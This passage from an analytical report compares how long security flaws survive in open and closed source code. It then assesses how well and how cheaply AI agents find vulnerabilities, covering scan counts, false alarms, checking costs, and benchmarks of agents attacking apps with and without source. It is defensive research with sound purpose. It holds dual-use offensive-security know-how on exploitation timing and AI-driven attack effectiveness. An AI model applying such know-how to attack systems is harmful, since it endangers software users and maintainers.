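| Operating system | Windows 2000: 30%; Windows XP: 31%; Mac OS X: 7% | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4: 15%; Debian 3.1: 14% |
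| Database | Oracle 10g: 13% | MySQL 5: 24%; PostgreSQL 8: 12% |

Microsoft made six of the nine closed packages, so the closed median largely reflects its patching. Apple, Oracle and IBM, the other closed vendors in the sample, left few known flaws unpatched. Microsoft's unpatched share ranged from 4 per cent for Office to 66 per cent for its browser, though both were closed source. Schryen concluded that patching depends on the individual vendor's policy. He also noted that no open project was as bad as the worst closed products, and suggested that open development may prevent "extremely bad" patching. The sample had only eight open packages, so this is only a reasonable guess.

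He found no statistically significant difference in how severe the flaws were either. About 30 per cent of published flaws were highly severe in the median open package, compared with 46 per cent in the median closed one. The p-value was 0.06, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the two groups were alike, just above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. A test on 17 packages can easily miss a real difference, so this result is not evidence that the two are equal.

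Schryen did not try to measure how quickly vendors wrote patches, because the database's dates lagged behind the real disclosures by unknown amounts. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using records from CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of reported flaws, and from the security site SecurityFocus. They found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. The flaws dated from 2001 to 2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog whose author re-plotted the data.

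This is compatible with Schryen's result, since one vendor may fix most flaws promptly and ignore the rest, while another fixes everything slowly. It is also the best direct evidence that openness helped defenders. But Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw to the public made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Publishing code and publishing flaws are separate policies, since a closed vendor can disclose its flaws and an open project can discuss them in private. The two often go together, so it is easy to credit one with the effect of the other.

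### How quickly attackers used them

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied what attackers do once a flaw is known. His 2010 paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Exploitation Attempts Based on Vulnerabilities in Open Source Software*, used two years of records from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. Their intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack, had raised 400 million alerts. Ransbotham matched these to the vulnerability database and sorted the affected products by hand into open and closed. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, attempts to exploit flaws in open-source software began about three days sooner than those against closed-source software and eventually spread roughly 50 per cent more widely.

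He explained this by suggesting that attackers can read the source to learn exactly where a known flaw is and how to use it. Ransbotham later argued in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* that open code could be safer because many readers may find flaws before release, but that the same access may help attackers exploit flaws found afterwards. His alerts are evidence only about flaws found after release. A project could lose three days after each disclosure and still be safer overall if its readers had removed enough flaws before release.

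A contributor from the security firm Immunity, dave (2010), raised two objections on the Dailydave mailing list. The first was that a single widely exploited flaw in WordPress, an open-source program for running websites, could skew the whole result. The second was that Microsoft releases its patches together on one day a month. When a vendor publishes a dozen fixes at once, attackers can pick the most useful flaws and ignore the others, so the average flaw in closed software looks less attractive than it would on its own.

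Later data make the WordPress objection more serious. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation?*, Allodi examined 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's sensors recorded between 2009 and 2012, which used 374 vulnerabilities. For some software, as few as 5 per cent of the exploited flaws accounted for about 95 per cent of the attacks. When attacks are that concentrated, the total for open source may depend on a handful of flaws, and 400 million alerts provide much less information than one would expect from so many. This problem affects the three-day difference in timing less than the difference in volume, because each flaw has only one first attack, however many follow.

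Ransbotham also found that attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw, and did so sooner, once a signature was available for it. A signature is a pattern that lets a detection system recognise an attack on a particular flaw. He suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signatures to the flaws, which can happen with closed software too. Defenders can hardly avoid this if they want to share their defences.

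Three days is also short compared with the time users take to update. *Patching Delays* cites research in which the median share of vulnerable machines patched by the time an exploit became public was at most 14 per cent. It adds that the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, and the theft of data on more than 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax, all used flaws for which patches had existed for months. An attacker who starts three days earlier gains some advantage, but most of the victims will still be vulnerable three weeks later.

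### A secret stockpile

All of these studies begin with flaws that the public already knows about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, of the American research organisation RAND, instead obtained records of flaws that somebody had found and kept secret. The records came from a private group of researchers, whom they called BUSBY. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a conference talk about the study, Ablon described the group as a stand-in for a nation state. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Of these, 123 were for closed code, 74 were for open code, and ten were mixed or fit neither label.

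The interval here runs from when BUSBY finds a flaw to when someone else makes it public, so it differs from the four in the table. It leaves out how long the flaw had already been in the code, but it captures something the other studies don't measure, which is how long an attacker could keep using a flaw before it became public.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, and leaving them out would have made flaws seem to stay secret for less time than they did. Ablon and Bogart therefore used a method from medicine, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each flaw for as long as it was observed. Suppose ten flaws are being observed and one becomes public, so nine-tenths remain secret. The records for two others then end while they are still secret, and those two leave the count. When another flaw becomes public, it is one of the seven still being observed, so the estimated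 share still secret is 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77 per cent.

This analysis was limited to 127 exploits with known discovery dates. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three-quarters within 9.5 years. Calculating an average required extending the curve past the end of the data. The exponential curve used for this assumes that a flaw is equally likely to become public in any year, however long it has already lasted, and gives an average of 6.9 years. It puts the halfway point at 4.8 years and the three-quarters point at 9.6, so it fits well except at the start, where flaws became public a little faster than it predicts. About 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile became known to others within a year.

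Whether code was open or closed made no detectable difference to how long a vulnerability stayed secret. The estimated average was 6.51 years in open code (95 per cent confidence interval 4.50 to 9.43) and 6.93 years in closed code (4.95 to 9.70). The p-value was 0.729, so a gap at least this large would be common if there were no real difference between the two. Nothing else about a flaw predicted how long it would stay secret. Exploits for Linux seemed to last somewhat longer than those for Windows, 8.6 years against 6.4, but the difference between Linux and everything else was not statistically significant.

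The sample is too small to show that openness makes no difference. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, only about 28 open-source flaws and 34 closed-source ones became public during the study. A rough calculation from the two intervals, which is not in the study, puts the ratio of closed to open lifetimes anywhere between 0.65 and 1.76, so secret flaws in closed code might last anywhere from a third less long to three-quarters longer than those in open code. Ablon and Bogart say the lack of significant differences may be due to a lack of data, and they recommend that others test again whether open and closed code are similar.

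Some exclusions may matter as well. The study left out 21 exploits whose flaws had disappeared when developers revised the code, without any public recognition of a security problem. A company's secret repair would probably look much the same from outside. If closed vendors often find and fix flaws quietly, some of their fastest fixes would be among those 21, and flaws in closed code would seem to last longer than they did. The study also omitted an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations.

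BUSBY's flaws may also be unusual, because a group that sells or uses exploits picks reliable, valuable flaws and has reason to prefer ones it thinks nobody else will notice. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the collection "small and potentially idiosyncratic". It added that the study shows how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiling mostly worry about how often a hostile state finds the same flaws and keeps them secret too.

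### How long flaws last in open code

Anyone can study the history of open code. Its version control system records who changed each line and when, so a researcher can start from a fix and work back to the change that introduced the flaw.

Despite Raymond's law, the typical security flaw in open-source code was not found quickly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Frank Li and Vern Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects and found that a third of the flaws had been in the code for more than three years. GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source projects, reported in 2020 that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years. An older study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pride themselves on security, found that flaws in its original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

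Tracing a fix back to the vulnerability's origin often gives the wrong date. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) showed that these errors largely cancel out in a big enough sample, so the average can be accurate even when individual dates are not. Vulnerabilities lasted around four years on average, but this varied greatly between projects, from about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, which is also open source. Chromium has Google's security staff behind it, while OpenSSL had a single full-time developer for much of its history. The difference in average lifetime between these two projects, a factor of more than three, is larger than any difference between open and closed code that would be consistent with the RAND figures.

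Akhavani and colleagues studied far more projects, combining two public databases into 31,267 vulnerability reports on 14,675 open-source packages. They measured the time from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed release, which averaged from 847 days for Rust packages to 1,473 days for Ruby packages. They left C and C++ out of this part because those languages have no central package catalogue. The omission matters because a lot of older and more security-critical software, including OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, is written in C.

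Over the study period, the average lifespan across all the catalogues rose from 1,056 days to 1,956, an increase of 85 per cent. The paper treats this as a possible sign that security is declining, but it could equally be a sign that people are searching harder. Suppose a package's reviewers find four flaws in a year, each one year old, and an auditor then finds four more that are nine years old. The average lifespan for that year rises from one year to five, even though the package is now safer than before. If nobody reviews a package, its flaws don't enter the average, however old they are.

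Average lifetimes can also rise because the code is getting older. A package first published in 2014 could contain a flaw no more than three years old in 2017, but one up to ten years old by 2024. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the flaws fixed each year had been rising, and they attributed part of the rise to the growing age of the code. So a longer average lifetime is poor evidence that defenders are doing worse, and if AI review works, these figures should rise at first.

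### Did more developers help?

If Linus's law holds for security, projects with more contributors should have fewer flaws or fix them sooner. The studies that tested this found either the opposite relationship or none.

*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested Linus's law on the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Akhavani and colleagues found that more contributors did not necessarily mean shorter lifespans for vulnerabilities.

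Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, found something similar for repairs. They searched the history of 173 million code repositories for changes that mentioned a CVE number, and measured the time from the first public trace of a flaw to the last change that mentioned it in a project. The median was 34 days. Projects with more than 1,000 authors took a median of 68 days, and smaller ones 24 to 28. Grouped by number of core developers, projects with 5 to 50 were fastest, at 20 days, while those with fewer took 29 and those with more took 61.

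None of this shows that extra developers cause harm. More developers work on the files that are largest, most complicated and most central to a program, and these would have more flaws whoever worked on them. People probably also search such files more, so more of their flaws are found. Big projects also contain code from many other projects and have more old versions to repair, so the last change that mentions a CVE number is likely to come later. All the associations that Przymus and colleagues report are also weak. The number of authors scored 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that a factor doesn't help predict repair time and 1 means that it ranks every case correctly.

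These studies also count people who write code, while Raymond's argument was about people who test and read it. Every new author may add flaws as well as find them. A fairer test would count qualified readers, but version control systems don't record who reads a file without changing it. The evidence does rule out using a project's number of contributors as a measure of its safety, as many people do.

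The 34-day median also calls for some caution, because Przymus and colleagues included only repairs completed within a year, which removed about 35,000 of 98,000 cases. If all of those were real repairs that took longer than a year, the median for the whole set would be a little under 150 days. The true median is probably between the two, because developers sometimes mention an old CVE number for other reasons. The figure also leaves out repairs where the developer didn't mention the CVE number.

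### What is missing from the record

Closed vendors have more opportunity to fix flaws without mentioning them, which could badly distort a comparison. In a hypothetical closed program with 100 flaws, the company's staff find 80 after an average of six months, fix them in routine updates and tell nobody. Outsiders find the other 20 after an average of five years, and only those get CVE numbers. The true average lifetime is 1.4 years, but the average calculated from public records is five. If an open project had the same flaws and fixes, a patient researcher could find many of the 80 unannounced fixes in its version history and get much closer to the true average.

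A vendor's public record can also look better than it should, because a flaw does not appear there if the company learns of it, decides that nobody else will find it and leaves it in place. Jay Lyman, an analyst who commented on Ransbotham's study for LinuxInsider, asked how many flaws in proprietary code people had discovered but not reported. No outsider can answer that, so we can't tell whether the published figures for closed code are too high or too low, let alone by how much.

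Outsiders usually can't see when a flaw entered closed code either. They can test old binaries, but only those the company released, and a vendor's warning often lists only the versions it still supports. A flaw introduced in 2004 may therefore be recorded as a flaw in the 2012 edition. This makes closed flaws look younger than they are, which is the opposite of the error caused by secret repairs.

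How much people search for flaws also differs from product to product. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined up to a decade of data on popular open and closed products, concentrating on the time from a version's release to its first disclosed vulnerability. They found that this time depended much more on factors outside the software than on the software's own properties. In Schryen's sample, nobody published a flaw in Microsoft Office 2003 for 316 days after its release, in the open-source web server Apache 2 for 367 days, or in IBM's DB2 database for 460 days. We can't tell from the published record whether the code was good, few people were looking, or people looked and kept quiet.

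Even perfect measurements of how long flaws last would not settle whether openness helps defenders. Secrecy slows both attackers and outsiders who want to help, so flaws in closed code may last longer without being more dangerous. The three cases that illustrated Anderson's model, each with 100 hours of defensive effort, show how lifetimes can mislead. If everyone on the defenders' side who finds a flaw reports it, the flaw's expected life is inversely proportional to the defenders' effective effort.

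| Source advantage λ | Vendor's share of defensive effort | Lifetime of flaws, closed ÷ open | Attackers' discoveries, open ÷ closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.09 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 1.02 | 1.18 |

In the first case, flaws last 3.6 times as long in closed code, but attackers find fewer of them there. In the second and third, lifetimes are almost the same, as in the RAND study, but publication would help attackers a great deal in the second and barely matter in the third. We therefore can't tell from the RAND result which of the two applies. Measuring λ, or how the vendor's effort compares with everybody else's, would help, but none of these studies attempted either.

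### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with pairs of programs that do the same job and have similar numbers of users, as Schryen's did. Vendors of closed software would have to give researchers their private version histories and bug records, including the flaws their own staff found. The researchers could then date every flaw from the change that introduced it and measure each of the four intervals separately. They would need many more than 62 flaws that had reached the end of their lives. They would also need a rule for classifying flaws in shared code, since most closed products contain open-source libraries and a flaw like Heartbleed belongs to both groups.

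They would still have data only on flaws that somebody had already found. To correct for that, the same experts would have to spend the same number of hours searching each program's source code and record the age of every flaw they found. This would reveal the flaws that had survived in each kind of code, even in programs not popular enough for anyone to have searched before.

Another approach would be to follow one program before and after its owner published the source. The code and most of the users would stay the same, so a change in how long vulnerabilities lasted would be easier to attribute to publication. But companies don't choose at random which programs to open. Some publish code they are proud of and others publish code they no longer want to maintain, and either motive could affect vulnerability lifetimes as much as new readers could.

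## How well and how cheaply does AI find vulnerabilities?

A fair comparison of open and closed code would require searching many programs equally hard, which nobody could afford when human experts did all the searching. AI agents can now do much of that work. They have found decades-old flaws in some of the most closely examined open-source code, for between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars in model fees per flaw. People still have to check what the agents report, which now takes longer than searching and often costs more.

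### How an AI review works

Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, has published its procedure for finding vulnerabilities with AI. A program runs an AI model separately on each of the hundreds of controllers in the code, the parts that handle requests from users' browsers. An agent then tries to write a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw in a full working copy of Discourse, isolated from real systems. If the agent can't, the company drops the flaw. Otherwise the report joins a queue for the staff, along with a draft fix. One monthly release contained fixes for 50 security issues that such scans had found.

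Scanning all of Discourse's code would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's retail prices. Discourse does it for about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription, and attributes the lower cost to heavy subsidies. The year before, the company spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans, and it considers the AI results significantly better.

Anthropic uses a similar method with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Agents start with the highest-scoring files, and each takes a different one so that hundreds of copies don't all report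 the same bug. Another copy of the model then reads each report and filters out trivial problems.

Programmers already had two automated ways to look for flaws. Fuzzing feeds a running program millions of random inputs and records the crashes. Static analysis checks the code for suspicious patterns without running it. In InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, Thomas Ptacek points out that fuzzers find crashes without explaining them, and that static analysers produce many hypothetical bugs that people have to sort at great expense. An AI agent can read the code to guess where a flaw might be, run the program to test that guess, and explain how harmful input would reach the faulty line.

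FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that had survived for 16 years. The flaw affects only files quite unlike ordinary video, and the random inputs used in fuzzing would seldom produce such a file. But fuzzing is still especially effective at finding bugs in the Chrome browser that arise when distant parts of the code interact, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

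Automatic testing works best for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these reliably, so it can be used to check whether a report is real. All 112 such reports about Firefox that Anthropic sent Mozilla from an earlier model were real. A missing permission check causes no crash, so somebody testing for one has to know what the program should have allowed.

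### The search that found the OpenBSD flaw

Mythos Preview's best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw was in a feature that tells a sender which pieces of a transmission have arrived. It came from two mistakes, one usually harmless and the other in a branch of the code that looked impossible to reach, so a reviewer who noticed only one could reasonably have dismissed it.

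Anthropic ran its agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost roughly $500, not counting the cost of checking it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

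### What the totals count

AI models discovered few vulnerabilities before 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first AI discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability to 2024 and puts the totals reported through most of 2025 in single or double digits. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports one of those totals. By October 2025, Google DeepMind had used another agent, CodeMender, to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 vulnerabilities.

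Since then, companies have announced thousands of vulnerabilities at a time, but they count different things. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives several numbers, as of May, for a single search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 23,019 | Raw findings of any severity |
| 6,202 | Raw findings that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical |
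| 1,752 | Those among the 6,202 that people had checked |
| 1,587 | Checked findings that were real |
| 1,094 | Real findings that the checkers also rated high or critical |

Anthropic projected from these results that the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 severe flaws. In *Security and Vendor response*, written for the British organisation OpenUK, Saini objects that vendors' totals are "largely self-reported and not directly comparable". He lists 6,202 as Anthropic's figure and 3,900 as IBM's. IBM credits Mythos Preview with identifying 3,900 severe flaws, which matches Anthropic's projection, but people had confirmed only 1,094 severe flaws. Another company on his list, Chainguard, reported 18,016 "vulnerability instances" among its customers. These involved 886 distinct CVEs, so Chainguard counted each about 20 times on average.

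By their own count, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their software. One of them, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 severe. Mozilla credited Anthropic's model with 271 fixes in one version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks, which usually finds five to ten bugs a month, found 75 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

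OpenAI announced that its Codex Security agent had scanned 1.2 million commits (individual changes to code) in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These are raw findings, rated by the tool itself. For its work on open-source projects, OpenAI reported 14 assigned CVE numbers. It also said false positives had fallen by more than half, but without the starting rate, that could mean a drop from 80 per cent to 40 or from 10 to 5.

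Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI found some of these bugs, and people and older tools found others. A count of fixes is still more reliable than a count of findings, because Google's developers thought each bug worth fixing.

The most recent large count is from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities from all its models on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. The confirmed bugs include some that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check.

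### How many reports are false alarms?

In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody could judge Anthropic's best finds without knowing how often the unfiltered model was wrong. The 94.2 per cent figure only partly addresses this, because Anthropic's procedure discards weak reports before people see them. It also sends the most severe reports for review first, so the remaining 31,590 may contain more mistakes.

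People who receive the reports have also noticed an improvement. InfoQ quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux maintainer, as saying that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. Josh Aas of ISRG writes that an AI report to an open-source project was quite likely to be worthless in 2025 but probably describes a real bug in 2026. He adds that the reports are still often wrong about how serious the bug is.

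Anthropic's figures support him on severity. In April, its contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports. By May, they had checked far more of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and only 69 per cent of those that were real vulnerabilities deserved such a rating. Maintainers who fix the highest-rated reports first will spend some time on minor bugs.

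### Can cheap models do the same?

A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recover most of the same analysis. Fort has a commercial interest in the answer because he founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. He looked at two flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The FreeBSD flaw is simpler. It is a missing size check, much like the one in the invented photograph program.

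Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, told them where the function's data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including an open-weight model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of them, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code robust.

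A reader then gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by testing six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired code. A report from such models therefore multiplies the odds that the code is faulty by only 1.5. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, the chance that a flagged function has one is about 1.5 in 1,000.

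False alarms are the main reason why recognising a flaw in a chosen snippet is so much easier than finding it in a whole code base. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files. Suppose that 20 of them contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags all 20 but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would produce about 3,500 false alarms, and only one report in 176 would be real.

Whoever chooses the snippet has already done part of the analysis, because they know which function matters and which facts from other files the model will need. For the OpenBSD test, AISLE's prompt pointed to the arithmetic that caused the vulnerability. Fort acknowledged that he hadn't tested a search of a whole code base.

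Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a rerun under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and none of the 80 tries fully identified either flaw. The models did better when given only the faulty function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, though Opus fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in only one of eight tries. DeepSeek R1 once listed everything that made the OpenBSD code unsafe but concluded that it was safe.

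Eight tries are few compared with Anthropic's thousand. A model that finds a flaw in 30 per cent of tries will miss it in all eight about one time in 17. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* shows that the way the search divides the code matters too. Vidoc had each model split a file into chunks and then assigned a separate agent to each chunk. With this method, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three tries, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tests. GPT-5.4 missed it all three times.

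Vidoc spent less than $30 a file, but it already knew which files to examine. Examining every file in the FreeBSD kernel at $30 each would cost about $1 million, which is why Anthropic first ranks the files.

In *System Over Model*, Fort used a very cheap model to read every file in the FreeBSD kernel. GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, examined the files over ten hours and put its own findings through several rounds of sceptical review. The FreeBSD scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the test runs together cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the automated review, and Fort's team looked more closely at the best 30 to 40. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old.

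The extra rounds made the models more selective. On the known FreeBSD flaw, six models now raised a false alarm about the repaired code in one of 18 runs, but they caught the flaw in only 13 of 18. Some of the models were different from before, so this comparison is rough. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again. Cheap models can evidently find real bugs in a large code base without hints, but nobody has shown that they can find the subtlest ones this way.

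Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a similar conclusion. Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish. The number of severe vulnerabilities published at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and older models might have found as many with the same budget.

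In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was that it generally raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves people time.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. Both estimates cover cyber skills in general, so the gap in finding vulnerabilities may differ.

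### How much do the models miss?

To measure how many flaws a search misses, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four code bases with 144 known flaws of one type, in which a website fails to check that users are entitled to the records they request. Precision is the share of a model's reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the known flaws that it finds.

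| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 76.5% | 21.8% | $8.62 |
| GLM 5.2 (open weights) | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open weights) | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

Even the best of these models missed more than 60 per cent of the flaws. Mythos did surprisingly badly, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored those results by a different method.

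The set-up around a model, meaning the software that controls what code it is given and which tools it can use, made more difference than the choice of model. One model's recall was 6.5 times as high with the best of three set-ups as with the worst. The highest recall with a specialised set-up was 72.2 per cent, though Semgrep, which sells such a set-up, has an interest in that result.

Low recall is a problem for defenders because, even after a clean scan, an attacker with a different model or set-up may find vulnerabilities that the maintainers missed. Google runs its models over the same code repeatedly because their answers vary. Variation between scans also supports Linus's law, since a stranger who scans public code with a different tool may find something new.

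### What a confirmed flaw costs

Let *S* be the model fees for a search that produces *R* reports, *h* the cost of checking one report, and *p* the share of reports that are real. Each confirmed flaw then costs

*S*/(*Rp*) + *h*/*p*.

The first term is the cost of searching, which shrinks towards zero as models get cheaper. If one $2,000 scan had found all 50 issues that Discourse fixed, each would have cost $40 to find. Semgrep's *Mythos* mentions two researchers who found more than 100 kernel bugs in 30 days at $4 per bug.

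The second term is the cost of checking, which doesn't fall with the price of models unless AI does the checking too. Google's staff used to need five to 30 minutes, sometimes more, to assess a report. If half an hour of an expert's time costs $50, the cost depends mainly on the number of false alarms.

| Case | Share of reports that are real | Checking cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that outside firms reviewed for Anthropic | 94% | $53 |
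| Mythos Preview on curl | 20% | $250 |
| The hypothetical scan of the FreeBSD kernel | 0.6% | $8,800 |

By the same estimate, reviewing Fort's best 30 to 40 findings would cost $1,500 to $2,000, at least 15 times as much as the search. A thorough check would probably take more than half an hour per finding. The firms that work for Anthropic, for example, reproduce each bug, reassess its severity and write a report for the maintainers.

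Anthropic says this human work is the step that limits how fast it can disclose vulnerabilities. On 22 May, 21,119 candidates had had no outside review, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By November the number had risen to 31,590, although the firms had reviewed more than three times as many candidates as in May. Part of the increase may be candidates found by other Claude models, which the later count includes.

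AI is starting to reduce the work of checking as well. Google now uses it to remove duplicates, reproduce bugs and assign them to developers, which the company estimates saves hundreds of hours a month. Attackers have less to check because they can let an agent try each candidate bug and ignore the failures, and they don't need to write reports or rank every bug by severity.

Searching therefore costs almost nothing for a large company or a well-funded attacker. A confirmed flaw costs a defender perhaps $50 to a few hundred dollars when the reports are good. That is still a lot for volunteers who receive hundreds of reports, and Aas warns that many open-source projects can't afford a thorough AI audit.

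## How much protection does hiding the source still give?

An owner who can't afford to audit public code can stop publishing it instead. In spring 2026 the scheduling company Cal.com and England's National Health Service did so, both citing AI. The protection they gained depends partly on the source advantage, λ, which an older estimate put at 3 to 5. Trials with AI agents suggest a λ of between 1 and 2 for phone apps and about 2 for services that run on their owner's machines. None of the trials measured λ directly, though, and one implies a far higher figure for binaries. Closing code that was already public protects it even less, because attackers can keep their copies.

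### The same programs with and without source

The most direct way to estimate λ is to have the same agents attack the same programs with and without the source. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with five AI agents and 13 open-source Android apps. In the runs without source, the agents had only the app as it ships, with its internal names scrambled to make it harder to read. They had two hours to build a working attack on a test copy. Some attacks used a malicious app on the victim's phone, while others targeted the server behind the app from an ordinary user's account. Hidden checks then looked for damage. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so one check was whether its server had recorded a false location for the phone.

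Each agent tried each attack on each app twice, and a case counted as a success if either try worked. The agents succeeded in 41 of 125 cases (32.8 per cent) with the source and 36 of 125 (28.8 per cent) without it. Most of the gain came from attacks on servers, where successes rose from 10 to 14 out of 60. Successes on the phone rose from 26 to 27 out of 65.

These are success rates, whereas λ compares speeds. Suppose an agent finds flaws at random at an average rate *r*, as in Anderson's model, so that its chance of success within T hours is 1 − exp(−*r*T). If it succeeds with probability *p* with the source and *q* without, then

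λ = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This conversion, which is not the researchers' own, gives a λ of about 1.2 for the whole trial.

The true figure is probably higher. The formula assumes that every target is equally hard, but if some flaws are easy and the rest nearly impossible, even a much faster agent gains few extra successes. The agents also found 17 distinct vulnerabilities with the source and 12 without, a bigger difference than the success rates suggest. And because all 13 apps are open source, their code may have been in the models' training data, which would have helped the agents that weren't given it. But the agents with the source also had unrestricted internet access, which may explain part of the gain.

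*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) reports much larger differences. Across ten web programs, agents detected the flaw in an average of 88 per cent of runs with the source and 61 per cent without it. For four binary programs, the averages were 90 and 8 per cent, which converts to a λ of about 26. Experiments on Windows show that agents with a strong model and the right tools can do far better than that on binaries.

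### Programs that ship to their users

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that finds vulnerabilities in closed-source Windows components. On a test set with 64 vulnerable functions, the agent found all 64. Ordinary coding agents missed up to 15, and the best conventional analyser found at most 35.

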